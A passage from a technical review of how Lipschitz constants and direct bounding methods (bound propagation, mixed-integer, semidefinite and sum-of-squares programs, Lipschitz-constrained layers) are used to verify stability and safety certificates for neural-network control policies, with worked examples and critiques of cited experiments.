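On the pendulum at ρ = 0.8, where the plain certificate's forced minimum is only 13, tighter Lipschitz bounds alone make the procedure almost seven times faster, a larger gain than from the logarithm alone. At ρ = 0.9, the forced minimum is 30, and only the baseline fails. At ρ = 0.95, the forced minimum is 63, and tighter bounds alone are no longer enough.

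The hard linear system provides the best evidence that the choice of Lipschitz bound can determine whether certification succeeds. With a logarithmic certificate, the layer product reaches only ρ = 0.99, while the tighter bounds reach 0.999999. On the ordinary linear system, the tighter bounds make little difference once the certificate is logarithmic, and both versions take about 50 seconds at every probability.

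Results on a fourth task, collision avoidance, follow the same pattern as the pendulum's. The baseline succeeds only at a probability of 0.8 and tighter bounds alone up to 0.99, while both logarithmic versions reach 0.999999. At that probability, tighter bounds cut the logarithmic version's time from 227 to 137 seconds.

### Three and four dimensions

In three dimensions, Badings and colleagues test a triple integrator, an extended version of the linear system, and a planar robot. For the triple integrator at ρ = 0.9, tighter Lipschitz bounds alone or the logarithm alone takes about 1,200 seconds, and using both takes 453. Tighter bounds alone fail at ρ = 0.99 and above. At ρ = 0.999999, the logarithm alone still succeeds in about 1,200 seconds, and using both takes 454.

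For the planar robot, only the combination succeeds at all. It takes about 300 to 400 seconds for probabilities up to 0.9999 and fails at 0.999999. The paper's statement that the method verifies the highest probabilities within 10 minutes therefore holds for the triple integrator but not for the robot.

In a preliminary experiment on a drone model with four state variables, 5 of 10 seeds reached ρ = 0.9999 within 90 minutes. This result would count as a failure by the criterion for the other tasks.

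### What differed besides the bound

The run times in this comparison measure the bound's effect on the whole procedure, including training, because the learner retrains both the policy and the certificate, and its training objective contains K. All variants start from the same policies, but a looser bound changes the objective and therefore the final networks. In the first version of the work, the average bound on L_π fell from 2.82 to 0.69 when ρ rose from 0.99 to 0.99995, which shows how strongly the policy can adapt. A strict test would freeze one policy and one certificate and check them with several Lipschitz bounds.

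The training settings may also put the plain certificates at a disadvantage. The training objective includes its own grid spacing, which in all four versions starts at 0.001 for most of the two-dimensional tasks and is multiplied by 0.8 each round. In the first version, Badings and colleagues had found that plain certificates need a spacing proportional to 1 − ρ. For the pendulum at ρ = 0.95, they used 0.0001. The later schedule reaches that spacing only after 11 rounds, and a typical run has 3 to 10.

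The results on the hard linear system support this suspicion. In the first version, a plain certificate with tighter bounds succeeded in an average of 598 seconds at ρ = 0.8 and 1,558 seconds at ρ = 0.9, both under 30 minutes, but the same combination never succeeded in the later test. The first version also used the softplus correction, different training settings and different hardware, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the dashes in the table do not prove that tighter bounds alone are useless for this task.

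Training settings can affect whether the procedure succeeds, even when the certificate and the bounds stay the same. Badings and colleagues also started from pendulum policies trained without a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms and three training lengths for each. At ρ = 0.999999, the procedure succeeded for 7 of these 12 combinations with one choice of values for two training settings, and for all 12 with another.

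The baseline also differs from the earlier verifier in its training objective. Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty on the Lipschitz constants of both networks. Badings and colleagues omit it because it has no substantial effect alongside their tighter bounds. The penalty might still have helped the baseline, although the term with K in the baseline's training objective already discourages large constants. Badings and colleagues report that their baseline is generally competitive with the published results of Žikelić and colleagues.

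The paper tests the tighter bounds only in combination, but its first version switched off the weighted norms, the averaged activations and the softplus correction one at a time, with 5 seeds and a one-hour limit. The full method was faster and reached higher probabilities than every reduced variant, up to 0.99995 on the linear system.

Neither version uses a semidefinite program (SDP). Badings and colleagues think such methods require too much computation because the procedure needs new Lipschitz constants several times per round. This is a good reason not to use them in the training objective, but the verifier needs only one bound per network in each round, and a round takes about 20 seconds. Judging by the timings of Fazlyab and colleagues, an SDP for 384 hidden units could take only a few seconds. It would be worth trying on the hard linear system, where the fast bound is loosest.

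### Related changes in 2026

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) derives a bound for checking certificates that prove that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. The bound uses a separate limit D_k on the slope in each coordinate. In a cell that extends r from its centre in each coordinate, the checked function differs from its value at the centre by at most r(D₁ + … + D_n), which is never more than the usual 2-norm bound r√n √(D₁² + … + D_n²). For limits of 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the two bounds are 4.3r and 8.0r, so the cells could be almost twice as wide. The paper's baseline experiments keep the 2-norm bound, so they do not measure this gain.

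*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates for continuous-time systems with random noise. It keeps the plain threshold 1/(1−ρ), so the same lower bound applies to the slope of its certificates. It uses guaranteed bounds for each cell instead of one global margin. The paper proves that if a network strictly satisfies all the conditions, these bounds are enough to verify the network once the cells are small enough. The theorem gives no upper limit on the number of cells, and a certificate with a large slope may need very many.

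*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) changes the type of bound by limiting the network's curvature as well as its slope. Each evaluation takes slightly more computation, but according to the paper, the verifier can rule out much larger parts of the search space.

### Whether the logarithm helps a stability certificate

Tighter bounds should also help the stability check, because its margin contains the same product. The benefit of the logarithm carries over only partly. A stability certificate has no success probability, so v doesn't have to rise from 1 to 10,000 over a short distance. But v still varies widely because it falls to zero at the equilibrium, and a global constant applies the slope at the edge of the region to states where v is tiny.

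For x' = x/2 with v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the composed constant is 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3. Since v falls by 0.75x² per step, the ordinary check with τ = 0.01 fails within 0.2 of the equilibrium. The logarithm of v falls by log 4 ≈ 1.39 per step, regardless of x. The magnitude of its slope is 2/|x|, which grows without limit near zero, so we have to exclude the states with |x| < r. On the remaining states, the composed constant is 4/r, and the check passes if 4τ/r is below 1.39. With the same grid, r can be as small as 0.03. The excluded radius is proportional to τ instead of √τ, so halving it requires a grid only twice as fine.

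## Local bounds and direct bounds on the decrease

Tightening the bound on L_π or changing the scale leaves the formula for the margin unchanged. That formula adds the slopes of v(x') and v(x) even where they nearly cancel in the difference, so the bound can be loose even when every component constant is exact. For example, the system x' = x + u with the policy u = −0.1x and the Lyapunov function v(x) = |x| has exact constants L_f = 1, L_π = 0.1 and L_v = 1, which give L_Δv = 1 × 1.1 + 1 = 2.1. But the closed loop is x' = 0.9x, so v changes by −0.1|x| per step, and the true Lipschitz constant of this change is 0.1.

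The grid check requires 0.1|x| to exceed 2.1τ, so it fails within 21τ of the origin. With the true constant of 0.1 in place of 2.1, it would fail only within τ. A better algorithm for L_π cannot reduce the 21τ radius, because L_π is already exact.

The loss is worst for short time steps, as the example x' = 0.99x showed, but there we can largely avoid it. Suppose x' = x + Δt r(x), where r is the rate of change of the state. Writing Δv as an integral of ∇v along the step from x to x' gives a different constant,

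Δt (L_v L_r + R L_∇v (1 + ½ Δt L_r))

where R is the largest magnitude of r, and L_r and L_∇v are the Lipschitz constants of r and ∇v. For r(x) = −x, v(x) = x² and Δt = 0.1 on the interval from −1 to 1, this is 0.41. The true constant is 0.38, and the composed one is 4.2. With Δt = 0.01 the new bound falls to 0.04, while the composed constant stays at about 4. The new bound is small because it treats the decrease as one function. It requires a smooth v, and a formula or at least a few constants for r.

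### Where a local constant must hold

Local constants address a different loss, which comes from using the steepest slope in the whole region at every grid point. They change nothing in the second-to-last example, because the slopes there are the same everywhere except at the origin, but they help a lot for most neural policies.

We can find a local Lipschitz constant for the policy by bounding its Jacobian over one grid cell. A program finds the range of slopes each hidden unit can have in that cell, as the local version of ECLipsE does, and then multiplies the weight matrices together with each layer's slope ranges between them. Shi and colleagues (2022) tighten such Jacobian bounds with linear bound propagation.

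The policy with the steep spike from the section on sampled estimates shows the benefit of local bounds. Its global constant is 100, so a valid global check fails everywhere. But the policy is zero outside a small cube that touches only 16 of the 4,096 grid cells. In the other cells, the local L_π is 0 and the required margin is 0.275 instead of 2.8. The 16 cells still fail, as they should. If we divide them further, the check can certify every level set V(c) with c below about 0.357, the lowest value of v at which the spike makes v rise.

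A local constant is valid only if it covers every pair of points that the proof compares. For a cell C around the grid point y, this means:

- L_π must hold on C.
- L_f must hold on a convex set that contains all the pairs (x, π(x)) with x in C.
- The L_v that bounds the change in the current state must hold on C.
- The L_v that bounds the change in the next state must hold wherever the next state could be.

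The last set is usually somewhere else in the state space. Let K = L_f (L_π + 1). The next state from y lies within β_n σ_n(y) of the prediction μ_n(y), and the next states from the rest of the cell lie within Kτ of that one. The second L_v must therefore hold on the 1-norm ball around μ_n(y) with radius β_n σ_n(y) + Kτ. If we call the two constants L_v,next and L_v,cell, the required margin is

(L_v,next K + L_v,cell) τ

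The 2017 claim that local constants for v preserve the guarantees is therefore correct if the program computes them on these sets, but not if it uses only the length of the gradient of v at the grid point.

For a counterexample, let v(x) = x₁² + 100x₂², and let the closed loop be

x₁' = 0, x₂' = 0.09x₁ + 0.9x₂

so that K = 0.9. Take the grid point (1, 0) and τ = 0.02. The gradient there is (2, 0), which suggests L_v = 2 and a margin of 2 × 1.9 × 0.02 = 0.076. The next state is (0, 0.09), so v falls from 1 to 0.81, and the grid point passes easily. But from the state (1, 0.02), in the same cell, the system moves to (0, 0.108), and v rises from 1.04 to 1.17. The state has left its level set in one step.

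The gradient at (1, 0) contains no information about the steep direction of v, which matters only once the state has moved. On the correct sets, L_v,next is 21.6 and L_v,cell is 4, so the margin is 0.47 and the check rightly fails. (For v(x) = ‖x‖², whose level sets are round, the shortcut happens to be safe with 2-norm constants. A state with a smaller v then always has a smaller gradient.)

Localization is also limited for learned dynamics, because the norm bound B_g yields a single constant L_g for the whole domain. An engineer can localize the constants of the policy, v and the known model h, but a local L_g needs a further assumption about the unknown error.

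### Refining only the cells that fail

The proof compares each state only with its own grid point, so τ can differ from cell to cell. A program can start with large cells, run the check, and split the ones that fail.

In the example with x' = 0.9x, a cell centred at y with half-width τ passes if τ is below |y| / 21, so cells can grow in proportion to their distance from the origin. Covering the states from 0.001 to 1 takes 73 such cells, compared with about 10,000 cells of equal width. With the true constant of 0.1, a single cell is enough.

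Refinement thus removes most of the extra computation caused by a small excluded region around the equilibrium, but a loose constant still increases the number of cells the program needs at each distance from the equilibrium.

### Bound propagation

The most direct way to keep the cancellation is to bound v(x') − v(x) over each cell, without computing any Lipschitz constant. However, a crude bound on this difference loses the cancellation again. On the cell from 0.5 to 1 in the same example, v(x') = 0.9x lies between 0.45 and 0.9, and v(x) lies between 0.5 and 1. Subtracting these ranges shows only that v rises by at most 0.4.

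Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing every bound as a linear function of the state. In this example, v(x') ≤ 0.9x and v(x) ≥ x, so the difference is at most −0.1x, which is at most −0.05 on the cell. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is the line u(z − l) / (u − l), and the lower bound is a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The program propagates these bounds through the policy, the dynamics and v. If the final bound is not negative, it splits the cell or fixes an undecided ReLU as active or inactive, then recomputes the bound. This procedure is branch and bound, which LipBaB applies to the gradient instead of the decrease.

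The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It requires f to be an explicit formula made of operations for which it has such bounds. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together, using gradients to search for violations, and ran the verifier after training.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, keep this procedure but relax the decrease condition. A policy that swings a pendulum up has to move it back and forth first, and it is hard to find a function that falls at every step of such a motion. They require only that a weighted average over the next M steps be lower than the current value:

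(1/M) Σ σ_i V(x_i) < V(x), where the weights σ_i ≥ 0 average at least 1

Because the average of the M later values is below V(x), at least one of them must be below V(x). Repeating the argument from the state with that lower value gives a decreasing sequence of values, and convergence follows with some additional continuity arguments.

However, the level set is no longer invariant, so a trajectory may leave it for a few steps. A robot that must avoid obstacles needs a separate guarantee for those steps. Long and colleagues therefore make the verifier confirm that all M states stay inside the box under study.

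They used α,β-CROWN to prove the condition for jointly trained policies and certificates on three systems. With three steps instead of one, the certified region grew from 42.9 to 89.6 for an inverted pendulum and from 21.8 to 23.9 for path tracking, which both have two state variables, and from 103 to 114 for a planar quadrotor, which has six. Verification took longer with more steps because the program has to bound every intermediate state. Since they retrained the policy for each number of steps, the gains reflect both the training and the relaxed condition.

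For policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Long and colleagues tested the condition at 10,000 random states of a pendulum (M = 15) and a million states of a cart-pole (M = 20), and it held at all of them. If the samples are independent, the sampling bound given earlier shows with 95% confidence that the condition fails on at most 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart-pole's. Long and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools cannot yet formally verify such policies.

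A grid check could not fill this gap. With fixed weights, the composed constant for M steps is

L_v ((1/M) Σ σ_i L_cl^i + 1)

where L_cl is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. For L_cl = 6, the value of L_f (L_π + 1) in the earlier grid example, one step gives 7L_v. Two steps with the weights 0.4 and 1.6 that Long and colleagues used for the pendulum give 31L_v, and 15 equally weighted steps give about 4 × 10¹⁰ L_v.

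### Bounds on second and third derivatives

A Lipschitz constant can also be part of a more accurate direct bound. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) verify a condition Φ(x) ≥ 0 over boxes, where Φ is, for example, the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls minus a small required rate. Let m be the centre of a box and w the vector of its half-widths. With a Lipschitz constant K, the lower bound on Φ in the box is

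Φ(m) − K‖w‖

If H bounds the second derivatives of Φ, a Taylor expansion gives

Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)| w − ½ H ‖w‖²

where the bars make every entry of the gradient positive. The second term uses the actual gradient of the whole expression, so cancellation within it is preserved. Only the last term is an estimate, and it shrinks with the square of the box size. A further version uses the exact second derivatives at m and a bound on the third. The program takes the largest of the three lower bounds and splits the box if it is negative.

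The second bound's advantage over the Lipschitz bound grows quickly with dimension. With K = H = 1, reducing the uncertainty in a box's minimum to 0.0001 requires boxes with ‖w‖ = 0.0001 under the Lipschitz bound, but boxes with ‖w‖ = 0.01 are small enough under the second bound. In four dimensions, the second bound therefore requires up to 10⁸ times fewer boxes.

Wei and colleagues use networks built to have a chosen Lipschitz constant so that they can get H and the third-derivative bound with little computation. For an ordinary network, the same kind of bound increases much faster with depth.

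They tested the method on six continuous-time systems with known dynamics and bounded disturbances. The table gives the time taken to check the decrease condition for a Lyapunov network with one hidden layer of 128 tanh units. The times in the two middle columns come from the same program on the same GPU. The last column gives times for dReal, a satisfiability solver that runs on a CPU. A dash means the paper reports no time.

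| System | State variables | Lipschitz constant only | Higher-order bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s | 989 s, half the trials over 1 h |
| Unicycle | 2 | – | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | – | 1.3 s | 107 s, most trials over 1 h |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

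The cart-pole result is the clearest evidence here for direct bounds, since both columns use the same networks, hardware and search. On the pendulum, the Lipschitz constant alone is faster, because extra boxes take little time in two dimensions and each derivative evaluation takes more time than it saves.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative. That verifier took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum and stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems. Those errors probably came from how it handled these particular formulas, because Long and colleagues used the same software for a six-state quadrotor in discrete time.

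This method still uses the policy's Lipschitz constant because the policies have ReLU units and limits on the control input, so they are not twice differentiable everywhere. Wei and colleagues therefore bound the policy's variation within a box by L_π‖w‖, which the decrease bound multiplies by the local effect of the control input on V. Their L_π is 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart-pole. A smaller local L_π in each box would speed up the check, and Wei and colleagues could compute one with the Jacobian bounds described above. For the robot arm, they already replace the global bounds on the derivatives of V with local ones.

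The program stops and reports success if either all lower bounds are non-negative or its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ differ by at most 10⁻⁶. In the second case, Φ could still be as low as −10⁻⁶. The required rate of decrease for the quadrotor is 10⁻⁶‖x‖, which is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ at the edge of the excluded ball around the equilibrium, so a run that ended this way would not rule out a tiny increase there. Requiring all lower bounds to be non-negative would fix this.

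### Mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver such as dReal searches for a state that violates the conditions, and the conditions hold if it rules out every state. It accepts general nonlinear formulas for f, but according to Wei and colleagues it uses only the values of the function over a box, not its derivatives. That would explain the last column of the table.

Mixed-integer programs represent a ReLU network exactly. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, its output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

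y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

where a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. These constraints are linear apart from the requirement that a be a whole number. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, write the policy, v(x) and v(x') in this form and ask a solver for a state where v does not fall by a required amount. Both copies of v depend on the same state, so the solver accounts for the cancellation between them, and neither L_π nor L_v enters this part of the proof.

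The dynamics are the exception, because f is generally not piecewise linear. Wu and colleagues divide the region into boxes and enclose each component of f between two linear functions on each box. If f has Lipschitz constant λ in the maximum norm, and p is the box's lowest corner, then

f_j(p) − λ Σ(x_i − p_i) ≤ f_j(x) ≤ f_j(p) + λ Σ(x_i − p_i)

(The control input, which adds a similar term, is omitted for simplicity.) Where f is convex or concave in one coordinate and monotone in the others, tangents and chords give much tighter linear bounds. The program starts with a few boxes. If the solver returns a counterexample, the program tests that state in the true dynamics and splits the box only if the counterexample is false.

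The method found provably stabilizing policies for all four test systems. Training and verification together took about 8 seconds for an inverted pendulum, 10 to 14 seconds for path tracking, up to 1.6 hours for a cart-pole, and an average of 13 hours for a planar drone with six state variables. The certified regions for the two harder systems covered only roughly 0.1% and 0.02% of the box.

Lipschitz constants return near the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues exclude a cube where every coordinate is below ε = 0.1 in magnitude. From a state in this cube, the system may jump out again, and they bound the jump with the product

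c = max(L_v, 1) × L_f × max(1, L_π + c₁)

where c₁ε bounds the policy's error at the equilibrium. If cε is below the level of the certified set, the system eventually stays within the level set V(cε). With L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5, L_π = 3 and c₁ = 0, cε is 0.9. With the loose bound L_π ≤ 60 it is 18, which may well exceed the certified level, in which case the theorem proves nothing about what happens after the state first reaches the cube. The same solver could find the largest value of v after one step from the cube, and this number could replace the product.

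### Stability proofs by semidefinite programming

LipSDP combines inequalities for the activations to bound a network's slope. The same inequalities can go directly into a stability proof. Take the scalar system

x' = 0.9x − 0.5 tanh(x)

The policy term has Lipschitz constant 0.5. If we know nothing else about it, two trajectories could move apart by a factor of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per step. Now let two states differ by δ and the corresponding values of tanh by e, so that e(δ − e) ≥ 0. Then

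(0.9δ − 0.5e)² + 0.9e(δ − e) = 0.81δ² − 0.65e² ≤ 0.81δ²

The next states therefore differ by at most 0.9|δ|. All trajectories approach each other, and since the origin is an equilibrium, they all converge to it. Knowing L_π exactly would not be enough to prove this, because a Lipschitz constant does not indicate whether the policy's action opposes the state.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) study this kind of proof for larger networks in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. The system must consist of a linear part, the network, and an uncertain part that satisfies a quadratic inequality. Their spacecraft docking example has four state variables and a policy correction with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. They bound how strongly a change in the thrust disturbance can affect the state. The full semidefinite program gives a bound of 1.15, while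 the best method that uses only a Lipschitz constant for the network gives 1.79.

The full program has a variable for every unit. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, it handled networks of 60 layers with 50 units each but ran out of memory at 80 layers. Wang and colleagues therefore split the condition into two parts. The first is a recursion over the early layers, which existing Lipschitz algorithms such as ECLipsE can process. The second is a small program that contains the linear system and the last two layers, so its size does not depend on the network's depth. In the docking example, the split method gives a bound of 1.23, close to that of the full program. For a one-dimensional system with a 5,000-layer network, it gives 6.92, compared with 7.61 from the best remaining Lipschitz method.

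Their certificate shows that trajectories approach each other, which does not by itself imply that they converge to a fixed point. The paper constructs a time-varying system that meets the condition but whose trajectories never converge. If one trajectory is known to converge, for example because it stays at an equilibrium, all trajectories converge to the same point.

Sum-of-squares programming extends the approach to polynomial dynamics. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a representation. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe each ReLU exactly, by

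y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0

The program then searches simultaneously for a Lyapunov function V and a sum-of-squares proof that V decreases. V may depend on the hidden units as well as the state, so it can have kinks where the policy does. The policy is fixed, and the method uses no Lipschitz constant.

But a decrease on a chosen set is not enough for stability, as one of their examples shows. For the unstable system x' = 2x on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, take V(x) = (x² − 4)² / 5. From x = 0.1 the state moves to 0.2, and V falls from 3.18 to 3.14. V falls at every state in the interval except zero, because it has a maximum at the equilibrium instead of a minimum. Earlier versions of the method ruled this out with a second program that looked for a level set inside the chosen set. Detailleur and colleagues instead either restrict the search to functions that are zero at the equilibrium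 and positive elsewhere, or search for an invariant set along with V and enlarge it step by step.

Their first numerical example is a mass on a spring with two state variables and a controller made of two smooth units that resemble softplus. The program found a fourth-degree Lyapunov function that proves stability from every starting state. As with other semidefinite programs, the solver's tolerance matters for a strict proof. The printed function has linear terms with coefficients of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so it dips below zero next to the equilibrium, by less than 10⁻¹⁶. Deleting these terms and checking the inequalities again should fix this.

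Exact analysis takes a lot of computation for larger networks. For a policy with two inputs, 64 hidden units and one output, the decrease condition can involve 134 variables, because each hidden unit appears once for the current state and once for the next. A general sum-of-squares certificate of degree four then requires a matrix with 9,180 rows, compared with 66 rows for LipSDP on the same policy.

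### What changes with a Gaussian-process model

All the direct methods except the simplest version of the mixed-integer method require more information about f than its values at grid points and a Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian process provides a formula for its mean, but the formula is hard to bound tightly. After n measurements, the mean is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, often with large weights of opposite sign. A program that bounds each term over a box and adds the results ignores the cancellation between terms. The standard deviation is even harder to bound because it involves the products of all pairs of kernel values, or 10,000 products for 100 measurements. The proof also has to cover every function inside the confidence band, and each new measurement changes the band.

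The methods cope with this to different degrees:

- Wei and colleagues suggest treating the model error as a disturbance whose size is at most ε(x), and they mention Gaussian-process bands as one source for ε. The resulting guarantee holds with the same probability as the band. The program needs a Lipschitz constant for ε, which for the squared-exponential kernel can be as large as β_n s / l. If the band has positive width at the equilibrium, the proof shows only that the system reaches a small region around it.
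- The mixed-integer method can replace f_j(p) by the ends of the confidence interval at p. It then needs L_f but still handles both networks exactly.
- The joint program of Wang and colleagues can include the unknown error g as its uncertain part, with the inequality that L_g implies. New data shrink σ_n and leave L_g as it was, so in this form the robot's measurements would not enlarge what it can certify.
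- Sum-of-squares programs would need polynomial bounds on the mean and the band, since the usual kernels are not polynomials.

A combination of the grid check and a direct bound seems more promising for safe exploration. For a state x in the cell around y, the next state is

h(x, π(x)) + μ_g(y) + e

Here h is the known model, μ_g(y) is the learned correction at the grid point with the input π(y), and e is an unknown vector with

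‖e‖₁ ≤ β_n σ_n(y) + L_g (‖x − y‖₁ + ‖π(x) − π(y)‖₁)

A verifier can bound the change in the policy over the cell and treat e as an extra input with a known range. It evaluates the Gaussian process only at the grid point and still accounts for the cancellation in the known part.

For the opening example with an added unknown error and L_g = 0.1, the composed constant is 1.1 × 1.1 + 1 = 2.21. In the combined check, the known part varies by 0.1τ over the cell and the unknown part by 0.1 × 1.1 × τ, so the grid allowance is 0.21τ. The model error β_n σ_n is the same in both checks. A more accurate known model allows a smaller L_g, which increases the advantage of treating h directly over using the composed constant.

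## Training policies and Lyapunov functions to have small constants

An engineer who trains the policy and the Lyapunov function can choose networks for which even a simple Lipschitz bound is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks for classification, splits the problem into building networks with a known Lipschitz constant and training them to keep large margins under that limit. The second task matters just as much in control, because a policy with too small a constant cannot stabilize the system, and a smaller L_v does not help if the decrease in v shrinks with it.

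### Scaling the Lyapunov function

The grid check passes at a point y if

v(y) − u_n(y, π(y)) > L_v (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1) τ

Suppose we divide v by ten. Then L_v, v(y) and u_n all become ten times smaller. In the earlier example with L_Δv = 14 and τ = 0.005, the required margin falls from 0.07 to 0.007, but the available decrease also falls from 0.07 to 0.007. Exactly the same grid points pass. Dividing both sides by L_v gives

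(v(y) − u_n(y, π(y))) / L_v > (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1) τ

The right side no longer depends on v, so training should make v decrease more relative to L_v. The ratio of the decrease to L_v depends on the shape of v. For the system x' = x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, v(x) = x² has L_v = 2 and falls by 0.03 in one step from x = 0.2, a ratio of 0.015. The function v(x) = |x| has L_v = 1 and falls by 0.1 in the same step, a ratio of 0.1. Its ratio is larger because its slope has the same size everywhere.

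Training can reduce a penalty on L_v by shrinking v, so the objective must also fix the scale of v, for example through a required decrease or a minimum value of v at the edge of the region.

Wei and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for their continuous-time certificates. Training succeeded at every limit on L_v they tried, and halving the limit from 1 to 0.5 reduced the time to check the decrease condition from 506 to 293 seconds for the quadrotor and from 9.5 to 5.1 hours for the robot arm. They warn that such speedups only reflect lower relative precision, because the verifier's tolerance stays the same while V shrinks, and that a very flat V is harder to train. Lower precision may not explain the whole speedup, however, because their bound on the curvature of V falls by a factor of 2.8 when the limit is halved, more than V itself has to shrink.

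### How strongly a policy must react

The policy can't simply be scaled, because the size of the control input matters. For example, the unstable system x' = 2x + u with the policy u = −kx has the closed loop x' = (2 − k)x, which converges to zero only if k is between 1 and 3. The policy's Lipschitz constant is |k|, so it must be greater than 1. The same is true of nonlinear policies with π(0) = 0. If L_π ≤ 1, then |π(x)| ≤ |x|, so the next state is at least as far from zero as the current one.

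The smallest k that stabilizes the system is also a poor choice for the grid check. With v(x) = |x|, L_v is 1 and L_f is 2 in the 1-norm, so L_Δv = 2k + 3.

| k = L_π | L_Δv | Decrease in v per step | Check fails within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 10% | 52τ |
| 1.5 | 6 | 50% | 12τ |
| 2 | 7 | 100% | 7τ |
| 2.5 | 8 | 50% | 16τ |

Lowering k from 2 to 1.1 shrinks the margin by a quarter but shrinks the decrease in the Lyapunov function by nine tenths, so a training method that only minimized L_π would make this system harder to certify.

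In Wei and colleagues' pendulum, gravity pushes the pole away from upright with 9.81 newton metres of torque per radian. Any policy smooth at the equilibrium needs at least this slope to counter this torque. They limit L_π to 38, about four times this minimum. They chose their limits to match or slightly exceed the gain of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller computed from the linearized dynamics, so that the network can react at least as strongly as a controller known to work locally.

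### Penalties on the bound

The simplest way to limit the constant is to add it to the training objective, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do for their pendulum policy in equation 7 of the 2017 paper. With their penalty weight λ = 1, and L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5 and τ = 0.005, reducing L_π by 1 lowers the objective by 2 × 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.015 per state. This incentive for a smooth policy is proportional to τ, so refining the grid weakens it unless λ is raised.

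Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, instead penalize only the excess over a chosen limit K:

max(0, ‖A_n‖ ⋯ ‖A₁‖ − K)

Once the layer product is below K, the penalty is zero and training can focus on the decrease condition. Both kinds of penalty require computing the layer norms at every training step. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which trains networks for data transmission, describes the usual shortcut, power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by AᵀA until it settles on the direction that A stretches most. Stopping early underestimates the norm. This does little harm during training, but the final certificate needs an upper bound.

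The layer product is usually loose, but Kuang and colleagues find that it becomes tight when training penalizes it. Many sets of weights give nearly the same function, and the penalty moves training towards those with a small product. For example, the matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1) multiply to the identity, which has constant 1, but the product of their norms is 10. Replacing both with the identity leaves the function unchanged and lowers the product to 1. For linear networks that represent the identity, they prove that the product is smallest exactly when it is tight.

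A penalty does not guarantee that the network will meet the limit. During training, Kuang and colleagues multiply the penalty's weight by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the weight rises while the bound is above the target and falls once it is below. Because the bound moves back and forth across the target, the program has to save a network from a step at which the target was met.

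### Layers that satisfy the bound by construction

Other methods build the limit into the network, so that no choice of parameters can violate it. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying the network's input and output by √γ gives it a bound of γ. Orthogonal layers make all singular values equal to 1, so that a matrix doesn't shrink some directions while preserving others.

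Both methods still rely on the layer product. Wang and Manchester (2023) used the condition behind LipSDP to construct a less restrictive layer, the Sandwich layer:

h ↦ √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

Here φ is the activation, with slopes between 0 and 1 as in LipSDP, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries ψ_i. To obtain A and B, take any square matrix X and any matrix Y of the right shape, and compute

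Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹

This is a Cayley transform, and its result always satisfies AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Training can change X, Y, b and the logarithms of the ψ_i without constraints, using ordinary gradient steps.

Every such layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the 2-norm. Let the layer's input change by δ, let d and e be the resulting changes in the units' inputs and outputs, and write z = Ψe. As in the derivation of LipSDP, e_i (d_i − e_i) ≥ 0 for every unit. Multiplying by ψ_i² and adding up gives ‖z‖² ≤ √2 zᵀBδ. The layer's output changes by √2 Aᵀz, and therefore

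‖√2 Aᵀz‖² = 2‖z‖² − 2‖Bᵀz‖²

≤ 2√2 zᵀBδ − 2‖Bᵀz‖²

= ‖δ‖² − ‖δ − √2 Bᵀz‖² ≤ ‖δ‖²

A network made of these layers, with a final matrix of norm at most 1 and the same factors of √γ, has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. Wei and colleagues also subtract the network's output at the origin, which makes the output zero at the equilibrium without changing the constant. This bound does not guarantee that the policy stabilizes the system. A policy with p outputs also still needs the usual factor of √p in the 1-norm theorem.

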